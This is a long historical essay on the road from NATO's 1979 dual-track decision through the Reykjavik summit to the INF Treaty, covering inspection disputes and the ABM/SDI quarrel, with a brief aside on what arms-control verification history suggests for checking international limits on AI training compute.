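# From the Reykjavik summit to the INF Treaty, and what the case suggests for verifying AI agreements

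## The missiles, the earlier talks and the problem of checking

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, and each had stationed inspectors at the gates of a factory on the other's territory. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

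Reagan and Gorbachev had met at Reykjavik fourteen months before they signed the treaty, and had left without an agreement. Missile defence divided them there more than the INF missiles did. An older dispute over whether the Soviet Union would ever let foreign inspectors in underlay both subjects.

### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union drew roughly level with the United States in strategic arms, the long-range weapons each could use to strike the other's homeland. Soon afterwards it began to replace two ageing shorter-range missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, with a new one, the SS-20. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the SS-20 was accurate, and its crews could hide it and move it quickly. It carried three warheads, each with its own target, while the older missiles carried one. Its range of 5,000 kilometres covered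 all of Western Europe and, from bases in the eastern Soviet Union, most of Asia.

There is little sign that Moscow considered how Europeans would react to this. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, who told American interviewers that a few party secretaries responsible for arms production had made the decision with only the defence minister, under heavy pressure from the missile designers and factories and without expert advice. Meanwhile, the Soviet General Staff was losing faith in the kind of war such a missile was meant for. Its doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but its own studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield would not manage even 50, and that most would die of radiation.

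Soviet missiles had been able to hit Western Europe for years, but the SS-20 caused alarm because it cast doubt on NATO's doctrine of "flexible response". NATO promised to answer an attack at a suitable level and threatened to escalate step by step to America's strategic forces. In *Looking Back*, Gottemoeller (2007) describes these steps as a chain in which the SS-20 exposed a missing link, because NATO had no land-based missile of similar range and accuracy. After an SS-20 strike, an American president would have had to choose between short-range weapons that could not reach Soviet territory and strategic forces whose use would invite a strike on the United States. Europeans feared that the president would do nothing.

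NATO's foreign and defence ministers, without France, met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and adopted what became known as the dual-track decision. They would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, all with single warheads, starting in December 1983. Meanwhile, the United States would offer to negotiate equal limits on American and Soviet missiles of this kind. The ministers also required that any limits be "adequately verifiable" (NATO, 1979). As Gottemoeller observes, the allies were preparing to deploy missiles in the hope of bargaining them away. Moscow at first refused preliminary talks unless NATO revoked the decision, then relented in July 1980.

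The Pershing II particularly frightened Soviet leaders because it left them so little time to react. Moscow and the Western peace movements put the time from launch to impact at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at fifteen to twenty. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) attributes the difference to the Warsaw Pact's weaker reconnaissance, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. On that account, the lower figure is roughly the warning time and the higher one the flight time. American specialists argued that the missile lacked the range and accuracy to wipe out the Soviet leadership in a single strike. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Gorbachev never believed them and called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". The SS-20 posed no comparable threat to Washington, since Alaska was the only part of the United States it could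 reach.

Reagan took office in 1981 and needed an opening position for the talks. He wanted a proposal that could fit into one sentence and that, in his words, "sounds like real disarmament". The State Department preferred a trade in which both sides kept some missiles, which it thought Moscow might accept. Reagan instead adopted a proposal from Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence. He announced at the National Press Club on 18 November that the United States would cancel its Pershing II and cruise missile deployments if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s.

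On paper this "zero option" was lopsided. A newspaper report of 20 November 1981, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, compared some 1,100 Soviet warheads already in place with 572 NATO missiles that would not be operational for at least two years. Perle expected Moscow to refuse. In his diary for 18 November, the day of the speech, Reagan (1981) noted that the Soviet news agency, Tass, was "screaming bloody murder". Gottemoeller nonetheless credits Reagan with the right instinct, because ordinary people could understand the offer at a time when many of them were marching against the new missiles. The best-known protest took place at Greenham Common, a British air base due to receive cruise missiles. Six years later the two governments signed a treaty close to the zero option.

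The Soviet side responded by proposing a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side. British and French weapons would count towards the Western total, and there would be no new American missiles in Europe. Washington insisted on a bilateral deal that excluded British and French forces. Neither government gave way on the main point, and the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, when American deployment went ahead. There were no INF negotiations in 1984, and American missiles went into West Germany, Italy and Britain on schedule.

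### Missile defence enters the talks

By then a second dispute had opened, over defences against strategic missiles. The two countries had limited these in 1972 in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut the two areas to one. Both sides also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The reasoning was that a country without a nationwide shield stays exposed to retaliation, and so has little to gain from striking first. At Reykjavik the two governments would argue over how far the ban on development and testing applied to laboratory work.

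Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation for security. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983 he asked whether the United States could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil", and ordered a long-term research programme to find out, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, promised to stay within the ABM Treaty and warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century. He also acknowledged that defences paired with offensive weapons can look like preparation for attack, the objection Moscow would press hardest. He named no technology, but the Energy Department describes SDI as a satellite-based system for destroying missiles and warheads in space. According to the introduction to a teaching edition of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense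 and National Security* (1983), the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system. Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s could not count on it failing.

In January 1985 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to restart negotiations under a new name, the Nuclear and Space Talks. Each government would send one delegation, divided into three groups for strategic arms, INF missiles, and defence and space. The ministers also agreed to consider all the questions "in their interrelationship". That phrase was central to much of the next two years of negotiation because it gave Moscow formal grounds for the package, the Soviet demand that the three subjects be settled together or not at all. Moscow could therefore justify withholding an INF agreement until Washington accepted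 limits on SDI. Soviet diplomats did not hold to the link consistently, and in the autumn of 1985 they hinted that an INF agreement might stand alone.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva that November. They issued a joint statement in favour of an interim INF accord, and the United States then proposed a limit of 140 launchers for each side in Europe. The summit's private effect on Gorbachev may have mattered more, as he came away convinced that Reagan really did want to get rid of nuclear weapons.

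Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had been secretly preparing a disarmament plan with a small group of officers since the spring of 1985, and held it back until the leadership seemed likely to accept it. Gorbachev announced it on 15 January 1986 as a three-stage programme to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage would remove American and Soviet INF missiles from Europe and halve both sides' strategic forces. Savranskaya and Blanton see an evident military motive, since a Europe without nuclear weapons would have removed the Pershing II and left the Soviet bloc with its advantage in conventional troops. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, admitted that the plan contained an element of propaganda. Yet Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary three days after the announcement that Gorbachev seemed to have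 decided to end the arms race "at all costs". Both readings can be true if the generals drafted the plan for military advantage and Gorbachev adopted it to end the arms race.

Washington replied in late February with its own timetable. It proposed 140 launchers for each side in Europe with proportionate cuts in Asia, a further halving in 1988, and no INF missiles anywhere by the end of 1989. It also outlined verification, or how each side would check that the other was complying.

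### Satellites, earthquakes and inspectors

Until then the superpowers had checked on each other from a distance. In the ABM Treaty and its companion of 1972, the Interim Agreement on strategic weapons, they relied on "national technical means". The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls this a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites, though the term also covers a state's other remote sensors. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, each side also agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them. But the Interim Agreement, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), did not require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices to make monitoring easier.

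Satellite monitoring worked well for missile silos and large radars, which stay in place, but poorly for the mobile SS-20. A satellite can photograph a launcher in the open, but not the launchers under a roof or whatever leaves a factory in a closed railway wagon. A reliable count would need inspectors on the ground, which Moscow had been refusing for a generation.

The clearest case is the negotiation between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs pick up underground explosions, but American officials held that many of these signals could not be told apart from those of earthquakes, and wanted to send inspectors to a sample of the doubtful ones. The number they proposed, 20 visits a year, was originally meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the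 Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

The Soviet position was that a country's own seismic stations were enough. But late in 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Premier Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. He believed, or claimed to believe, that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already asked for only two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten; the two conversations had been informal, with no interpreter present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. At dinner on 28 December, Dobrynin told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that the principle was now settled and only the number of inspections was in dispute, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962).

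He was too hopeful. By April the two sides were still apart on the number of inspections, at three against seven, and they also disagreed about what to settle first. President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described the impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev, which the State Department sent to Moscow in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and thought the rest would follow easily, but Kennedy and Macmillan would not fix it until they knew how an inspection would work.

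Kennedy had earlier admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. But Khrushchev worried more about what even honest inspectors might see. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion also had some basis, since President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers.

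According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told Harriman in Moscow on 15 July 1963 that he would permit no inspections, and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union turned at once to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no on-site inspections, and signed it on 5 August. The ban left out underground tests, which became routine.

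Two years later, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), its officials estimated that better instruments had made three inspections as useful as seven had been in 1963. Their paper did not say how many inspections Washington should ask for, and Khrushchev's offer was no longer available. The U.S. Joint Chiefs doubted that any small number would help, because a test that instruments did not detect would give no reason to request an inspection.

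People who want governments to agree on limits for artificial intelligence study this history because compliance with those limits would also be hard to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends the 1963 talks to designers of such limits because neither the three yearly inspections the Soviet Union offered nor the seven the United States wanted came from a seismologist. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. In AI, compute means the processing done by AI chips, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), or the chips themselves. A training run is the long computation that makes a model from data. It produces the numbers that make up the model, called weights, which anyone who holds them can copy like any other file. Large training runs need big, power-hungry data centres, which are easy to see, but the records that would show what ran inside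 them could also expose commercial and military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union also feared exposing secrets, but they accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty.

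## How Reagan and Gorbachev bargained at Reykjavik

By the autumn of 1986 Gorbachev's January plan had led nowhere and the delegations in Geneva were stuck. On 15 September he wrote to Reagan suggesting they meet soon, perhaps in Iceland or London, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, carried the letter to Washington. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) notes that Reagan, reading the translation, underlined a sentence accusing Washington of seeking a pretext to worsen relations, and another complaining that the two governments were no closer to an arms agreement.

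Reagan accepted on condition that Moscow release 25 people, among them the dissident Yuri Orlov and Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist whom the Soviet authorities had accused of spying. Gorbachev agreed. Reagan raised human rights again at the summit and promised not to exploit any concession in public. *The Reykjavik Summit 40 Years Later* (2026), the National Security Archive's collection of documents for the anniversary, concludes that this quiet pressure worked.

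### Unequal preparation

The two governments prepared for different kinds of meeting. On 4 October Gorbachev told the officials drafting his position that it must have "breakthrough potential", and that it should take American interests into account and give strategic weapons priority over nuclear testing. His final aim was still to abolish nuclear weapons. Four days later he warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the meeting might fail, but he ruled out half-measures and suggested concessions on intermediate-range missiles and on British and French weapons. The Politburo, which could have overruled him, therefore knew before he left Moscow what he meant to concede.

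Washington did not know what Gorbachev was planning. In a memo of 2 October, Shultz told Reagan to treat the trip as preparation for a later summit in the United States. He wanted to stress progress "without permitting the impression that Reykjavik itself was a Summit". On the day Gorbachev gave his instructions, Stephen Sestanovich, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, predicted that the Soviet leader would be evasive even about a future summit and that Reagan would have to draw him out. In its briefing book, the State Department assumed that the two men might at best agree on a number of ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet one of 6,400. Shultz later recalled "a unique sense of uncertainty in the air", according to the Nuclear Museum's account of the summit.

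Officials had nevertheless done more groundwork than these forecasts suggest. Thomas Simons, who took the American notes at two of the four sessions, said that experts from both countries had reviewed every issue in the relationship in August (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). Paul Nitze, the senior American arms control adviser, had also met the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov in Washington. According to Nitze, they agreed in principle that any intermediate-range warheads outside Europe should be equal in number, with the Soviet ones in Soviet Asia and the American ones on American soil. Reagan and Gorbachev later adopted that arrangement at Reykjavik.

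### Saturday's two sessions

Both governments kept records of the talks. The American records are notetakers' summaries in the third person, so they mostly paraphrase Reagan and Gorbachev. Moscow published its own version in 1993. Savranskaya and Blanton compared the two and found differences of wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

Reagan and Gorbachev met at 10:40 a.m. on 11 October in Hofdi House, each with an interpreter and a notetaker. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev complained that negotiators had been through 50 or 100 variants of a deal and said it was time to concentrate on one or two. Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust but verify", and said any reductions would need effective checks. Gorbachev smiled and said he knew the proverb.

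The foreign ministers then joined them and Gorbachev presented his proposals. He offered to cut strategic arms by half, with a substantial reduction in the heavy land-based missiles that most worried the Americans. He no longer counted the American aircraft and missiles based in Europe, which earlier Soviet proposals had included because they could reach Soviet territory. He proposed that both sides remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the Soviet Union would stop asking to count British and French forces, a demand that had helped block the talks of 1981 to 1983. Missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometres would stay at existing levels while the two sides negotiated reductions. Talks on the Soviet missiles in Asia could follow.

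In exchange, Gorbachev wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to confine work on space weapons to laboratories during that time. He also wanted negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. He said the Soviet Union would accept verification by any means necessary, including on-site inspection, whereas Khrushchev had ended up refusing all inspections in 1963.

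Reagan called the proposals encouraging but kept to positions he already held. He accepted zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe, provided Moscow also reduced its missiles in Asia, which were mobile and could be brought within range of Europe. He then spoke at length about SDI, offering to let Soviet observers watch the tests and to share the results. Gorbachev replied that he hoped these were only preliminary remarks, since he had brought new proposals and wanted a response to each.

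Over lunch the American team met in the embassy's secure room. "This is the best Soviet proposal we have received in twenty-five years," Nitze told them. Perle, the author of the zero option, saw how much the Soviets had conceded, but warned that they could move their missiles to Asia and bring them back later. Shultz described the meeting in his memoirs, and an editors' note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second session reprints his account.

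That afternoon Reagan read out a prepared reply. He proposed limiting each side to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads on ballistic missiles and air-launched cruise missiles. For intermediate-range missiles he suggested 100 warheads per side in Europe and 100 per side elsewhere. He also wanted the two sides to exchange data on their missiles, watch each other destroy missiles, and monitor those that remained, partly by on-site inspection.

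Gorbachev thought that limits and sublimits of this kind had kept the negotiators going round in circles. He produced a sheet listing both countries' nuclear forces and proposed halving every category on it. Reagan said the idea was interesting but the experts should look at it, because he did not know all the numbers and believed that equal percentage cuts would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Gorbachev answered that this was "not a matter for the experts". He handed Reagan the sheet and told him that he now had all the Soviet secrets. He said that unless the two of them decided, the subject would go back to the delegations and everyone would get more of the porridge they had been eating for years.

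On intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev teased Reagan for no longer liking America's own zero option. Reagan said he liked it a lot, but on a global basis. Gorbachev asked whether he would accept zero in Europe if they found a solution for the missiles in Asia, and Reagan said yes. They agreed that their experts would start work at eight that evening.

### The experts' night

The American team included Nitze, Perle, Max Kampelman, who headed the delegation in Geneva, and the retired general Edward Rowny. Marshal Akhromeyev led the Soviet team. This was an unusual job for a serving marshal, but he knew the subject better than most diplomats did from his work on the January plan.

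The Soviet minutes, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), record a slow start to the delegations' talks. Akhromeyev put forward Gorbachev's proposal to cut every category by half, and the two sides argued over how Reagan had responded to it a few hours earlier. Nitze said he thought Reagan had not accepted it. Akhromeyev and his colleagues replied that Reagan had not rejected it either, and had promised to examine it.

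The two sides also disagreed about the arithmetic of halving their arsenals. The Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental land-based missiles and the United States about 1,020, so halving both totals would keep the Soviet lead. Nitze would not discuss unequal levels. He offered Reagan's ceilings of 1,600 and 6,000, with smaller limits inside them. Karpov pointed out that the United States had roughly 2,200 launchers, so a cut to 1,600 would be well short of half. When Akhromeyev asked how the American position differed from the one Washington had tabled in Geneva in September, Nitze said only that he had set it out clearly.

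The deadlock eased after a break, during which Akhromeyev reported to his leadership. He returned with a new formula under which both sides would cut by half and end up with equal numbers. Nitze stopped insisting on most of the smaller limits for the time being, and the two men wrote down 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads. Akhromeyev also solved the problem of how to count bombers, which can carry many bombs but must get past air defences that missiles avoid. He suggested counting a bomber that carried only bombs as one warhead. This pleasantly surprised Rowny, who had discussed the idea with two Soviet officials in September. He tells the story in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

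The two sides spent several hours on ship-launched cruise missiles without reaching agreement. Perle explained that the launchers for nuclear and conventional versions were identical, so an inspector could not tell how many nuclear missiles a ship carried. Akhromeyev thought that inspection rules could solve this problem, and that a treaty halving some weapons while leaving others unlimited would be worthless to Moscow. Both men had a point, and they left the problem to future negotiators.

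On INF missiles, Nitze returned to the understandings he had reached with Karpov, but Akhromeyev told him that all of that was "in the past". Gorbachev had now offered zero in Europe. Nitze answered that this was unacceptable if the Soviet Union kept 500 or 600 warheads in Asia. He asked for a concrete Asian figure, which Akhromeyev could not give. Akhromeyev proposed that they report the disagreement to their leaders, who might settle it in the morning. The two did agree in principle on the checks Reagan had listed, and Akhromeyev wanted similar ones for strategic arms.

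Savranskaya and Blanton fault the American team for practically disregarding Gorbachev's new proposals and bargaining from papers that the leaders' talks had made out of date. The minutes largely support this criticism on strategic arms. But Reagan had instructed the team himself that evening, and Nitze brought the figures that Reagan had read aloud that afternoon. On Asia, the two sides disagreed on only one number, and Akhromeyev had no authority to change the Soviet position. According to Rowny, the session ended at six in the morning.

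### Sunday

Both leaders opened the third session by saying they were disappointed with the experts. Reagan again proposed that each side keep 100 intermediate-range warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere. Gorbachev rejected this as a makeshift solution, and they argued about whether British and French weapons belonged to NATO. Reagan said those weapons were for the two countries' own defence. Gorbachev called this a banality and said Moscow knew how closely NATO had integrated British forces, down to their targets. He then asked whether Reagan would accept zero in Europe with equal numbers left in Asia.

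Reagan worried that any Soviet missiles in Asia could be moved west. Gorbachev replied that under a verified agreement, finding one such missile could nullify the whole treaty. After further argument, he accepted the American formula for Asia. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records him listing the terms. Neither side would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union would have 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States would have 100 on its own territory. Shorter-range missiles would be frozen pending negotiations, and British and French forces would be left aside. Reagan said he agreed. Gorbachev said that was good and asked when the United States would start making concessions of its own.

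If Nitze's estimate was right, Gorbachev had just given up at least 400 warheads in Asia. He said he could not even compute the size of the reduction. By lunch, the two sides had settled a dispute that had occupied the delegations since 1981 and the experts for part of the previous night.

For the rest of the morning, the leaders could not agree on the ABM Treaty or on how to describe talks on nuclear testing. They digressed into Marx, Lenin and why American cinemas showed so few Soviet films. Reagan asked whether they were really going to leave with nothing. Gorbachev said they were, but suggested that the foreign ministers try again during a break, which led to an unscheduled fourth session.

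Shultz and Shevardnadze spent about an hour on the text, and the leaders resumed at 3:25. The drafts had become much more ambitious. Both would halve strategic arms in five years, but they differed on the five years after that. The American draft would eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996, while the Soviet one would eliminate all strategic arms, including bombers. The distinction mattered to Moscow because, as the former Soviet negotiator Yuri Nazarkin (2021) explains, the Soviet Union was far from the United States and had no air bases nearby. A world with bombers but no missiles would have favoured the Americans.

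Reagan seems not to have noticed the difference until late in the afternoon. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the last session records him explaining that he first thought the Soviets had everything nuclear in mind, then heard during the break that they were mainly interested in ballistic missiles. As they sorted this out, he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that. "Let's do it," said Shultz. Reagan proposed handing the idea to the negotiators in Geneva so that Gorbachev could sign the agreement in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed. The conversation then returned to whether SDI could be tested outside the laboratory, and the summit ended there, shortly before seven in the evening.

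### What they had settled

The two men signed nothing, but by Sunday evening they had little left to argue about on offensive weapons.

| Subject | Common ground | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms | A cut by half in five years, to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Limits inside those totals; cruise missiles on ships |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None in Europe; 100 warheads each, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on US territory | Timetable |
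| Shorter-range missiles | A freeze, followed by talks on reductions | The final level |
| British and French forces | Outside the agreement | |
| Verification | Exchange of data, observed destruction and on-site inspection, in principle | All the procedures |

Gorbachev made most of the concessions. In two days he dropped the demands on British and French forces and on American aircraft based near Soviet borders, offered substantial cuts in the heaviest Soviet missiles, and proposed a numerical limit on missiles in Asia. Karpov and Akhromeyev could not have done this. A negotiator who abandons a demand without instructions exceeds his authority, and one who hints that he might abandon it weakens his side's position in the next round. Gorbachev could make several concessions at once because they were part of a larger exchange whose terms he alone could change on the spot.

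Gorbachev had limited freedom to bargain. He had cleared the main concessions with the Politburo beforehand and presented them suddenly for effect on the Americans. He told Reagan that he could not have made such proposals a year earlier and might not be able to repeat them a year later. He also insisted that all the elements formed a single package. Reagan opposed this linkage and had said the day before that a strategic deal should not be "held hostage" to progress elsewhere. Until they resolved that dispute, neither was bound by their common ground on missiles.

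Reagan conceded less than Gorbachev. He agreed to a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty, but under his own interpretation of it. He had proposed the zero option in 1981, and he was already proposing to eliminate ballistic missiles before the summit. Reykjavik is therefore weaker evidence for the power of face-to-face bargaining than it first appears, since it mostly shows what happened when Gorbachev arrived ready to make concessions that Reagan had requested years before.

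### Should leaders bargain this way?

Critics of the summit object above all to the last afternoon, when Reagan and Gorbachev spent a few minutes discussing giving up all their nuclear weapons. Reagan had no military study of the consequences in front of him. In November, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told the White House that eliminating even the ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies. Gorbachev, by contrast, had brought the chief of his General Staff to Reykjavik and put him in charge of the overnight negotiations.

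Reagan had not asked the allies either. He spoke of them often in the INF talks, telling Gorbachev that Asian and European governments insisted on cuts in Asia. But on Sunday morning he also said that once the two superpowers gave up their own weapons and together told others to do the same, it was hard to think of a country that would refuse.

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, would have refused. Britain was about to replace its submarine missiles with American-made Trident ballistic missiles, and under Reagan's own draft the United States would have had no ballistic missiles left by 1996. She believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace in Europe and that without them the West would be at a disadvantage against Soviet conventional forces. In her memoirs she wrote that hearing how far the Americans had been prepared to go was like an earthquake beneath her feet. She took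 her objections to Reagan at Camp David in November and left with a joint statement that listed an INF agreement and the 50 per cent strategic cut among the priorities and did not mention abolition.

American officials were uneasy too. According to the National Security Archive's anniversary collection, the American side tried to remove abolition from the historical record. For example, the directive that Reagan signed on 3 November includes a summary of the summit that omits what he and Shultz had said in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons.

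The method also invited simple mistakes. Delegations make such mistakes too, but they have weeks to find them. On Saturday the American interpreter gave Reagan's warhead limit as 7,500 instead of 6,000, and Gorbachev briefly thought the Americans had retreated from a 50 per cent cut to a 30 per cent cut. Shultz caught the error. Gorbachev's data sheet listed more than 500 American bombers, and Reagan said only a little over 200 of them worked.

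Defenders of the summit answer that no delegation would have reached these terms. In *Remembering Reykjavik*, Dvorkin (2017), a retired Soviet general who helped draft both the INF Treaty and START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, recalls that START I took at least five years of work, with dozens of footnotes to a page recording disagreements between the two sides. He argues that the drafters could not have found their compromises without political will at the top, and he traces the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads to the cut that Gorbachev proposed in Reykjavik. This is a participant's favourable judgement, but it concerns the part of the process he knew best. The historian Raymond Garthoff writes in *Reykjavik Summit* that the meeting ended in disarray but was, in retrospect, a breakthrough in strategic arms control.

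The idea of nuclear abolition also predated Reykjavik. *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (National Security Archive, 2016) documents a serious debate within the administration over Gorbachev's January plan. Many officials dismissed the plan as propaganda, but Reagan gave it real support and Washington consulted the allies. The allies had therefore heard the idea discussed, but not that an American president might agree to it at the summit.

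An article in War on the Rocks offers a more qualified defence, arguing that the INF Treaty needed Reagan's ambition, Nitze's skill at working the bureaucracy, and Gorbachev's own wish to reduce or eliminate nuclear weapons. The details of the summit fit this account better than the critics' or the enthusiasts'. Officials had spent months or years on the terms that lasted. Reagan had proposed the zero option in 1981, the two governments had endorsed a 50 per cent cut in principle at Geneva in 1985, and Nitze and Karpov had sketched the arrangement for warheads outside Europe before the summit. The leaders chose among these ideas and gave up the demands that stood in their way. On abolition, they went beyond what their officials had prepared and reached an agreement that Reagan's allies and generals would not support.

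## Why the talks collapsed over missile defence

By Sunday afternoon Reagan and Gorbachev had also agreed that neither country would leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The treaty let either side withdraw at six months' notice, so Reagan remarked that he was giving ten and a half years. They still had to settle how much work on missile defence each country could do in that time. According to the State Department's memorandum, Gorbachev's draft banned testing space-based components in space, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories". Reagan's draft let both sides continue the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted.

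The drafts also differed on what would follow the ten years. Reagan wanted each side to be free to deploy defences, while Gorbachev wanted them to negotiate first. This difference looked serious until Shultz asked whether the promise not to withdraw would lapse after the ten years, and Gorbachev answered that both sides could exercise all sorts of rights. Reagan suggested leaving the question of testing for their next summit, in Washington. Gorbachev refused, saying there was no package without agreement on testing.

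After an hour's break Reagan read out what he called his final effort. Gorbachev asked whether he had left out any mention of laboratories on purpose, and Reagan said he had. They spent the rest of the session on this point, apart from their exchange about abolishing nuclear weapons. Reagan said that conservative critics at home were already "kicking his brains out", and asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy more grain from American farmers, but that people would call him a fool if he went home having agreed to cut missiles while the Americans tested SDI in space. Reagan protested that they were about to lose everything over one word, and Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle.

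The American record ends with Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan. The Soviet version, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), has a sourer ending, in which Reagan tells Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

### What the ABM Treaty allowed

Reagan and Gorbachev both promised to observe the ABM Treaty strictly, but they disagreed about what it meant. The day after the summit, the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* traced the breakdown to a long-running argument over the treaty's text.

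The ABM Treaty banned space-based defences but allowed research on them. Under the narrow reading, which American officials gave the Senate in 1972, the ban covered every kind of technology and applied once a weapon moved from the laboratory to field tests of a prototype. The broad reading relied on a statement attached to the treaty, in which the two governments agreed to discuss limits if anyone created defences based on "other physical principles". In October 1985 Reagan's officials argued that lasers and particle beams fell into a separate category under this statement, so both countries could develop such weapons and test them even in space, and needed each other's agreement only to deploy them. After Congress and the allies protested, the administration said it would keep to the narrow reading as a matter of policy, but insisted that the broad one was legally correct.

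Gorbachev's clause would have ruled out the broad reading for ten years. It was also slightly stricter than the narrow reading, which still allowed experiments outdoors, or even in orbit, if they did not test a component of a working defence. Reagan told Gorbachev that there had been a "liberal" interpretation and a strict one from the beginning, and asked what difference it made. He also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation.

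Podvig (2026), in *Watching Reykjavik from Moscow*, notes that nobody properly defined "laboratory". Neither leader asked whether the word covered an outdoor test range or an orbiting research station. Gorbachev came closest to a definition when he offered to add the word "experimental", which would cover mock-ups, prototypes and samples, provided the work stayed in laboratories. Reagan answered that researchers eventually have to go outdoors to test what they have made. The word "laboratory" also mattered to him politically, because his critics would take it as proof that he had surrendered SDI.

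Some of those who would have had to work under the restriction thought it bearable. Gerold Yonas, the first chief scientist of the SDI programme, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that there was "plenty of wiggle room" in the definition and enough technical problems to keep his colleagues busy indoors for many years. Shultz had hoped for such a bargain. Before the summit he advised Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had the overcoat.

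### Insurance against a madman, or cover for a first strike

Reagan wanted SDI for a world that had already given up its missiles. He argued that someone might secretly rebuild them, and compared a defence to the gas masks that countries kept after banning chemical weapons. He asked why anyone would object to a shield against weapons that no longer existed. He admitted that his successors might find the system too expensive to build, and he offered to make it available to the Soviet Union.

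Gorbachev was worried about the years before the missiles were gone, when the Soviet Union would be destroying its means of retaliation while the United States learned how to stop whatever was left. Suppose a shield could stop 500 warheads. It would make little difference against an attack with 6,000, since 5,500 would get through. But if the United States struck first and destroyed nine-tenths of the Soviet force, Moscow could fire only 600 in return, and 100 would arrive. If both sides had already halved their arsenals to 3,000, the Soviet reply would be 300 warheads, and the shield could stop them all. As the cuts went ahead, a shield too weak to stop a full attack could therefore become strong enough to block Soviet retaliation.

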